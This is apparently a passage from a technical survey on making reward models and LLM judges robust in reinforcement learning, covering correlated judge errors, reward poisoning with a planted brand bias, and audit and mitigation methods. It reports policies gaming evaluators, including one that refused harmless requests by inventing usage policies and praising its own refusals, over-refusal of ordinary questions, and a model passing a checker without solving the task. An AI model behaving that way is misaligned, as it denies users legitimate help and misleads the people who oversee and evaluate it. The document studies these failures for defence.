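*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Every pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority.

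If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual error rates would be expected to reach about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which one it was.

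Models from the same developer can't account for this, because only two of the 36 pairs of judges share a developer. Even if both of those pairs had the highest correlation that Kohli observed, 0.603, the other 34 would still average about 0.38.

The result also held on two other datasets of this kind and on preference pairs from RewardBench, a task closer to reward modelling, where the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Kohli also cites a study of more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

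A correlation of this size would seriously weaken a second evaluator. In the earlier best-of-32 example, the winning response scored 2.9, and a second scorer with unrelated errors gave it about 1.5, its true value. If the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the second would give it about 2.0. Averaging many such scorers would still give about 2.0, because they would all share the same part of the first scorer's error. This is only an illustration, since Kohli measured right and wrong answers, and people also disagreed on many of the items. Judges may also share more or fewer errors on the outputs of a policy that has learned to exploit one of them.

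Judges can disagree a lot and still share errors. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries, with a reward based partly on a rubric that an LLM judge applied. They then had two judges from other model families rate the final answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between the two ratings of an answer averaged 0.12, and the team concluded that the judges were scoring independently. But one judge's average rating was about 0.64 and the other's was about 0.86. A constant gap of that size would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.11, so most of the disagreement could come from one judge being more generous.

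The study's better safeguard is that the judges never saw the rewritten queries. A separate model, frozen during training, answered the original question from the passages the query retrieved, and the judges rated that answer. Wording that the rubric judge happened to favor would have helped a query only if it led to better passages. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating from 0.743 to about 0.755, a small gain that both judges confirmed.

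### A policy that fooled the evaluator too

The policy model that Liu and colleagues found refusing harmless requests earned high scores from the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, by following a set routine. It claimed that the request broke a usage policy, invented a policy to fit the request, and then added an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The team had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the evaluator's instructions to stop answers written only to get a high score, because preliminary experiments had produced such answers.

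The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the answers of the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That win rate placed the policy above much stronger systems, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

The training judge was a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. The judge had been trained to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning, and the researchers found that this step was essential for training policies that scored well with the evaluator. Policies trained with judges that had learned only its scores eventually scored poorly with the evaluator. It seems that a training judge can come to resemble an evaluator so closely that the same answers exploit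 both, even when the two models differ in size and developer.

Because GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, its failure doesn't show whether another company's model would have caught the trick. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the evaluator itself from exploitation as an open problem.

An evaluator can also be too closely related to the model that wrote the training data, a problem known as preference leakage. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* cites earlier findings that LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family. This bias could have raised DR Tulu's scores on the two benchmarks that OpenAI models graded, because its fine-tuning examples came largely from GPT-5.

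### When a held-out reward model disagreed

A different reward model sometimes exposes a fault clearly. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) introduced MAESTRO, a method for training one policy to follow stated priorities such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They trained the policy with one reward model for each goal, then rescored the same responses, along with those of rival methods, using reward models not used in training.

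MAESTRO stayed ahead under the new reward models. A competing method, Rewards-in-Context, learns by imitation to write responses with a requested reward score. It scored well under the original reward models but fell far behind under the new ones. It seems to have learned what the original models reward, and much less of what they were supposed to measure.

The new scorers also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness model. When the instructions gave most of the weight to harmlessness, policies trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data refused ordinary questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals positively, while the held-out model scored them negatively.

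All the methods had this fault, so ranking them could have hidden it even with the new scorers. Lee and colleagues found it by comparing how the two models scored the same responses. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, a second dataset, because its prompts ask for harmful things and refusing is the right answer. A team that tested only on those prompts would have had no sign that the harmlessness model was faulty.

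### Checking the result with a program

Some tasks can be checked without relying on a model's opinion. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained policies to operate a computer using tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, which includes programs that inspect the result to determine whether the policy completed the task. They compared three model-based judges as rewards, including their own, SeekJudge. During training, both the judge and OSWorld's program evaluated every attempt.

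The table shows how many percentage points an 8-billion-parameter policy's pass rates rose over 75 training steps, averaged over three groups of tasks.

| Reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the program | Rise the program didn't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

A developer who relied on the judges' own verdicts would have chosen the CUAJudge run, where more than 80% of the apparent improvement was unconfirmed. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its policy also improved less than SeekJudge's, as measured by the program.

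The programs make mistakes too. On another benchmark, Wan and colleagues found 71 attempts on which a program and an LLM judge disagreed. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge sided with it on 48 of them. Some of the unconfirmed improvement could therefore be real, although CUAJudge's 25 points would be hard to explain by the programs' mistakes.

SeekJudge also wasn't fully independent of the check. Before training, the researchers calibrated its scores on about 1,000 attempts that OSWorld's programs had labelled. This could have brought its verdicts closer to the programs' and made the unconfirmed rise smaller.

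Using one checker for training and evaluation didn't produce the best test results here. Policies trained directly on the programs' verdicts had the highest success rates on the training tasks, but on new tasks, which the programs also graded, policies trained with SeekJudge did better by an average of 3.3 percentage points (standard error about 1.2). Finer-grained scores can't fully explain this gain, because in one group of tasks, a version of SeekJudge that returned only pass or fail, as the programs do, still led to a 35.9% success rate on new tasks, compared with 30.4% for the programs' verdicts.

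### Which differences matter most

The evidence suggests this order for what to change in a second evaluator, from least to most useful: the judge's instructions, its base model, its developer, the data behind it, and the method of checking. The ranking rests partly on judgement because most of these studies changed several things at once.

New instructions can reveal a fault in the old ones. The three-judge panel described in the previous section reversed its preference when the researchers removed the rubric. But rewording a prompt does little about errors that come from the models themselves. Kohli found about two effective votes under three versions of the instructions, and when the judges reasoned before answering.

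Using a different base model for the second evaluator helps against tricks that depend on one model's quirks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Llama-3-70B judge accepted meaningless answers, such as a single symbol, 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of hidden preferences when the judge and the policy came from different model families. The Qwen3 judge in Liu and colleagues' study shows that a different base model isn't always enough.

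An evaluator from another developer usually has a different base model and some different training data, so it should be a better choice than one that differs only in its base model. In Kohli's panel, the errors of judges from different developers still had an average correlation of about 0.38. In the translation study, scores on Google's MetricX improved when Unbabel's COMET chose the outputs.

Data ranks higher mainly because of poisoning. Two companies that train reward models on the same public preference pairs could both learn a bias that an attacker planted in them. Rando and Tramèr's 7- and 13-billion-parameter reward models both learned the backdoor from the same poisoned data, and a reward model trained on clean data was enough to measure the harm. The evaluator's data has to come from a separate source, because a random half of the same dataset would probably contain the same poison.

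Changing the method of checking has worked best so far. OSWorld's programs did not confirm most of CUAJudge's apparent gain, and Liu and colleagues discovered the invented usage policies by reading the answers. But a program can miss whatever it doesn't test, and the model being trained can exploit it too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to work out a general rule, but the program checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. One model listed the labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

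## Separating the jobs and auditing the reward model

Developers can address bias in a reward model by dividing its jobs among several models and by auditing it. Dividing the jobs can limit the damage from a bias that nobody has identified. An audit can identify the bias, which is usually necessary before a team can remove it.

### Four ways to divide the jobs

| Design | Faults that can still enter | Faults that become visible | Added cost |
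|---|---|---|---|
| One model does all three jobs | Any bias it has enters the data, the reward and the evaluation | None from its own scores | None |
| Separate evaluator | The same biases enter the data and the reward | Biases the evaluator lacks, if the test prompts bring them out | A second model that scores only test responses |
| Separate filter | Each model's biases enter through its own job, and a bias in both models compounds | Biases that only the filter has | A second model that scores every candidate for the training set |
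| All separate | The same as with a separate filter | Biases in the filter or the reward that the evaluator lacks | Two more models, ideally with separate preference data |

In the simplest version of the brand example, where one biased reward model filters the data and supplies the reward, a separate, unbiased evaluator would reveal the false gain but not prevent the bias. Its scores play no part in training, so the policy would still mention the brand in 87% of its responses. The team could decline to release the policy or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but even the first checkpoint of reinforcement learning would mention the brand in 47.6% of responses, because the filter had already put brand mentions into the fine-tuning data.

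A separate evaluator can be much more expensive per response than the training judge because it scores far fewer responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade every training response and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to grade test responses every 20 steps. On medical questions, Sonnet's score for the policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Developers who saw both curves would have had good reason to stop training near step 240, but Sonnet's scores did not affect what the policy learned.

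A separate filter can prevent some of the damage, because it controls what enters the training data. Brand mentions rise to 13.1% if only the reward model has the brand bonus, and to 47.6% if only the filter has it. But if both models learned the bonus from the same poisoned preference pairs, mentions reach 87%, the same as when one model does both jobs. Even a clean filter has to be applied early, since the clean reward model in Baumgärtner and colleagues' re-ranking test avoided the promoted brands only until they dominated the samples.

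Using more reward models also raises the chance that at least one is poisoned, but it makes severe contamination much less likely. Suppose that each model independently has a 10% chance of having the brand bonus. If one model is both filter and reward, mentions have a 10% chance of reaching 87%. With a separate model for each job, the chance that at least one has the bonus rises to 19%, but the chance of reaching 87% falls to 1%. On average, mentions fall from 10.5% to about 8%. If the two models share preference data, their chances of having the bonus are no longer independent, and most of this benefit disappears.

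### Matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test measures the size of a suspected bonus:

1. Choose a feature, such as mentions of a certain brand.
2. Collect responses from the policy and write a second version of each that differs only in that feature.
3. Score both versions with the reward model and subtract one score from the other.
4. Average the differences over many prompts.

If the edits don't affect quality, the average difference estimates b, which the team can put into the earlier formulas to predict the bonus's effect. Researchers often report instead how frequently the version with the feature wins, but this win rate, like accuracy, doesn't measure the size of the bonus.

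The edits need a control because adding a sentence about a brand also makes the response longer, so a reward model that favours length would seem to favour the brand. A third version with an equally long sentence about something else would separate the two effects. The test also needs enough pairs. With 200, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of bold text and lists, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a result of 55% could easily be chance.

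The main weakness of paired comparisons is that someone has to suspect the feature first. OpenAI could compare rewards for outputs with and without "goblin" because a researcher had already noticed the word. Testing 100 features with 200 pairs each takes 20,000 pairs, which is practical. But if the bias might depend on any one of 10,000 trigger words, testing every combination of feature and trigger word would take 200 million pairs.

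### Looking for changes in the training logs

Training logs can reveal a bias that nobody has thought to test for. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), an AI agent that searches these logs, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted bias. For each response, the agent received the prompt, rubric, training step and total score, but not the separate quality score or anything else that would have revealed the bonus.

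The agent could read responses, check for common signs of exploitation and write its own Python analyses. Its successful searches followed a similar pattern:

1. Compare responses from early and late in training.
2. Propose a shortcut that the later responses may be using, and measure how common it is at several steps.
3. Narrow down when the shortcut began to spread.
4. Read high-scoring responses from around that time, then report a starting step and the evidence for it.

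If no explanation held up, the agent could finish without raising an alert. The table compares the onsets it estimated using Qwen3.5-plus with the reference onsets that Wang and colleagues calculated from the hidden scores.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
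| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent detected exploitation in all six runs. Four of its onset estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. The average distance from the reference onset was 20 steps, mostly because the three-part format spread gradually.

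A general coding agent using the same model also detected all six, with an average error of 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three runs with or without access to the scores. RHDA cost about five cents per run.

The agent was better at finding when exploitation began than at explaining it. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it attributed the exploitation to growing response length, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". In the tone run, it attributed the exploitation to responses being padded with commentary about the answer. A team that relied on these explanations could run a matched-pair test on the wrong feature.

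The test also doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because the policy had exploited a bias in every run tested. CHERRL had two runs without exploitation, but this test didn't include them. The agent analyzed complete logs after training, so the test doesn't show how quickly it would detect exploitation during training.

If the reward model also filtered the fine-tuning data, brand mentions may already be common when reinforcement learning starts. The earliest responses in the reinforcement learning log would then be a misleading baseline, so monitoring also requires responses from the model before it was fine-tuned on the filtered data.

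### Looking inside the reward model

Another way to find possible problems in a reward model is to examine its internal activity. *SAFER* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that represents the activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The experiments used 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or an insult.

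The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. They then gave each feature a score that compares its total activity in preferred responses, h⁺, with its total activity in rejected ones, h⁻:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant C is the average total activity per feature. GPT-4o read text that activated the highest-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 32 features rated 5 and used them to score every preference pair.

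To check that these features mattered, the researchers altered the data and trained new reward models. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% when they removed 4% at random. In a poisoning test, reversing the labels on the 0.5% of pairs with the highest safety scores lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 89%. Reversing the same number of labels at random did no harm. An auditor with limited time could use these scores to decide which labels people should check first.

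This falls short of finding an unknown bias. The researchers knew they were looking for safety features, and filtering by GPT-4o's ratings would have removed a feature for a brand. An auditor could reverse that filter and look for features that strongly separate preferred from rejected responses but have no obvious connection with quality.

However, the formula would make a rare feature hard to find. Among features active only in preferred responses, one with average total activity scores 0.5, while one with a tenth of that activity scores only 0.09. A bias planted in 0.5% of the pairs could therefore rank well below ordinary features.

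The labels need checking too. GPT-4o labeled the top-ranked feature as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but the feature's positive score means it was more active in the preferred responses. It may activate on any discussion of such topics, including refusals.

### Testing a judge before training

Developers can also look for exploitable flaws before starting reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues, for example, estimated the expected number of undeserved rewards per step to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They did this by testing each judge on 471 maths problems and sampling 4,000 responses from the starting policy.

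The researchers recorded predictions before ten additional runs and correctly named the first pattern the policy exploited in nine of them. In the main experiments with the four core judges, the policy never exploited a pattern expected to earn fewer than 1.92 rewards per step. With three new judges, that threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy could have led developers to the worse option. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three runs.

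The researchers also tried repairing the judge with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern. When they blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. A team that repairs a flaw in a judge should therefore screen the judge again.

If the reward model also filters the training data, the team should use responses from the fine-tuned policy for screening. If filtering has raised a pattern from 2% to 47.6% of responses, a test on the original policy would underestimate the pattern's expected rewards per step by a factor of about 24.

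Like matched pairs, this screening covers only patterns on the list. The evidence is also limited to one small policy, which almost never produced the patterns until the researchers planted them.

### Judges that have to agree

Some methods try to make training less sensitive to a bias without identifying it. One uses several judges and ignores responses on which they disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with two judges that rated each response from 1 to 5. The reward was the average of the two ratings, weighted toward the more confident judge. If the ratings differed by more than a threshold, the response received its group's average reward, so it had no effect on the policy.

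The best ensemble, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, scored 0.364 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, against 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain depended on dropping disagreements, since the same pair scored only 0.330 without that step. On a science benchmark the ensemble led 0.412 to 0.406, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

GPT-4o-mini was also the HealthBench evaluator, so training and evaluation shared a judge in this experiment. When the researchers regraded the responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, the ensemble still came first. The result may depend on careful tuning. Liu and colleagues tried four thresholds with a different pair of judges. A threshold of 1.2 points gave a slightly higher score than keeping every response, but the other three gave lower scores.

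Suppose that two judges score quality identically, except that one adds 2 points for mentioning a brand. A disagreement threshold of 1.2 removes those responses from the update, so the policy gains nothing from the bonus. If the bonus is 1 point, the responses stay in, and an equal-weight average halves the bonus to 0.5. If both judges add 2 points, their scores match and the policy receives the full bonus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate shared biases, and warn that it could discard a response because one judge correctly detected a safety problem that the other missed.

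### Rewarding different criteria at each step

To apply rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of every rubric's criteria at each training step and scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. This makes it harder for a policy to rely on one easily exploited criterion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with and without dropout and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade both versions on the full rubrics.

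| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, about 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly reduced the damage from training too long. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A team with a good separate evaluator could have gained most of dropout's benefit by stopping at the best checkpoint instead, although many teams lack the resources for frequent evaluation. Almost all these results come from one training run per setting.

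Dropout doesn't help against a bias that affects every criterion. The confident tone in the earlier rubric example would add the same amount to the average mark whichever criteria remain. Even a bias in one criterion doesn't shrink, on average, relative to the other criteria. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies a response's expected advantage over its group by 1 − f. The division then removes that common factor. The remaining effect is extra noise, which is largest for responses that owe their advantage to a single criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows exploitation, but they don't treat the explanation as established.

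Near-duplicate criteria make random dropping even less effective. If three criteria reward the same habit, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised Sonnet's scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Removing a bias present in every criterion this way would require dropping the whole rubric.

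### Teaching the reward model to be pessimistic

A pessimistic reward model gives lower scores to responses that it might be overrating. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to choose the best of 64 responses. They then adjust it to reduce

$$\big[\text{average score of chosen responses} - \text{average score of reference responses}\big] + \lambda L$$

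where the reference responses come from a policy trained to imitate the dataset, L is the loss on the preference data, and λ sets the importance of fitting that data. The first part lowers the scores of responses that win selection. The second stops the reward model from becoming pessimistic about everything.

The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge compared the results with human summaries. Best-of-64 selection won 39.2% of comparisons with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. PPO without a KL penalty won 40.8% with the pessimistic model and 7.2% with the ordinary one, but restoring the penalty raised the ordinary model's win rate to 40.2%. In this test, the pessimistic reward model therefore largely replaced the KL penalty but did not produce a much better policy.

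Xu and colleagues didn't test pessimism on poisoned data, and it is less clear how it would handle a poisoned bias. If selection favours brand mentions, the chosen responses will contain more of them than the reference responses do, and the first part of the objective will push the bonus for brand mentions down. Poisoned preference pairs push it back up. On a pair of otherwise equal responses labelled in favour of the brand, a bonus of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, while no bonus gives 0.69. The outcome depends on λ and the number of poisoned pairs. Pessimism should work best against accidental overrating that the preference data barely supports, and worst against a bias that appears in much of the data.

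### Cleaning up after a biased reward model

Replacing a biased reward model corrects only future scoring. The examples it selected remain in the training set, and the policy's weights still reflect them. In the simplest brand example, further training with a clean reward model would not push the 87% rate down. If each mention lowers quality by 0.5 points, the rate starts at about 71%, and further training with a clean reward, β = 0.5 and the contaminated policy as the KL reference would lower it only to about 48%.

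Deleting the affected examples and retraining is more thorough, but the search must miss very few of them. Suppose 47.6% of a training set mentions the brand and a search finds 95% of those examples. After deletion, about 4.3% of the remaining examples mention it, still more than twice the original rate. The examples left behind matter most if the next reward model has the same flaw. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding that about 1% of reward-hacking examples in fine-tuning data was enough to make the behaviour return during reinforcement learning. If a feature leaves no searchable words, the team may be unable to recognise the affected examples.

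Records of how the examples were selected avoid this problem. For each one, a team would need to keep:

- the exact version of the reward model that selected it, and the preference data behind that version
- the selection rule, such as best of 32 or a score threshold
- the policy checkpoint that wrote it
- the rejected candidates, with their scores

The first item lets the team remove or recheck everything a faulty reward model selected, even if nobody can see the bias in the text. Keeping the rejected candidates takes far more storage, but it allows a clean reward model to choose again from the same responses. It also lets the team find biases it didn't already suspect. If a word appears in 2% of all candidates and 47.6% of the winners, comparing word frequencies will reveal the difference.

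To undo the effect on the weights, the team needs to know which reward model, KL reference and training set each run used. It can then restart from the last checkpoint that the faulty scores didn't influence, and trace any later models trained on the contaminated policy's outputs. If the team also used the faulty model to choose between checkpoints, it needs the rejected ones too, since it might have kept a different one with a clean evaluator.
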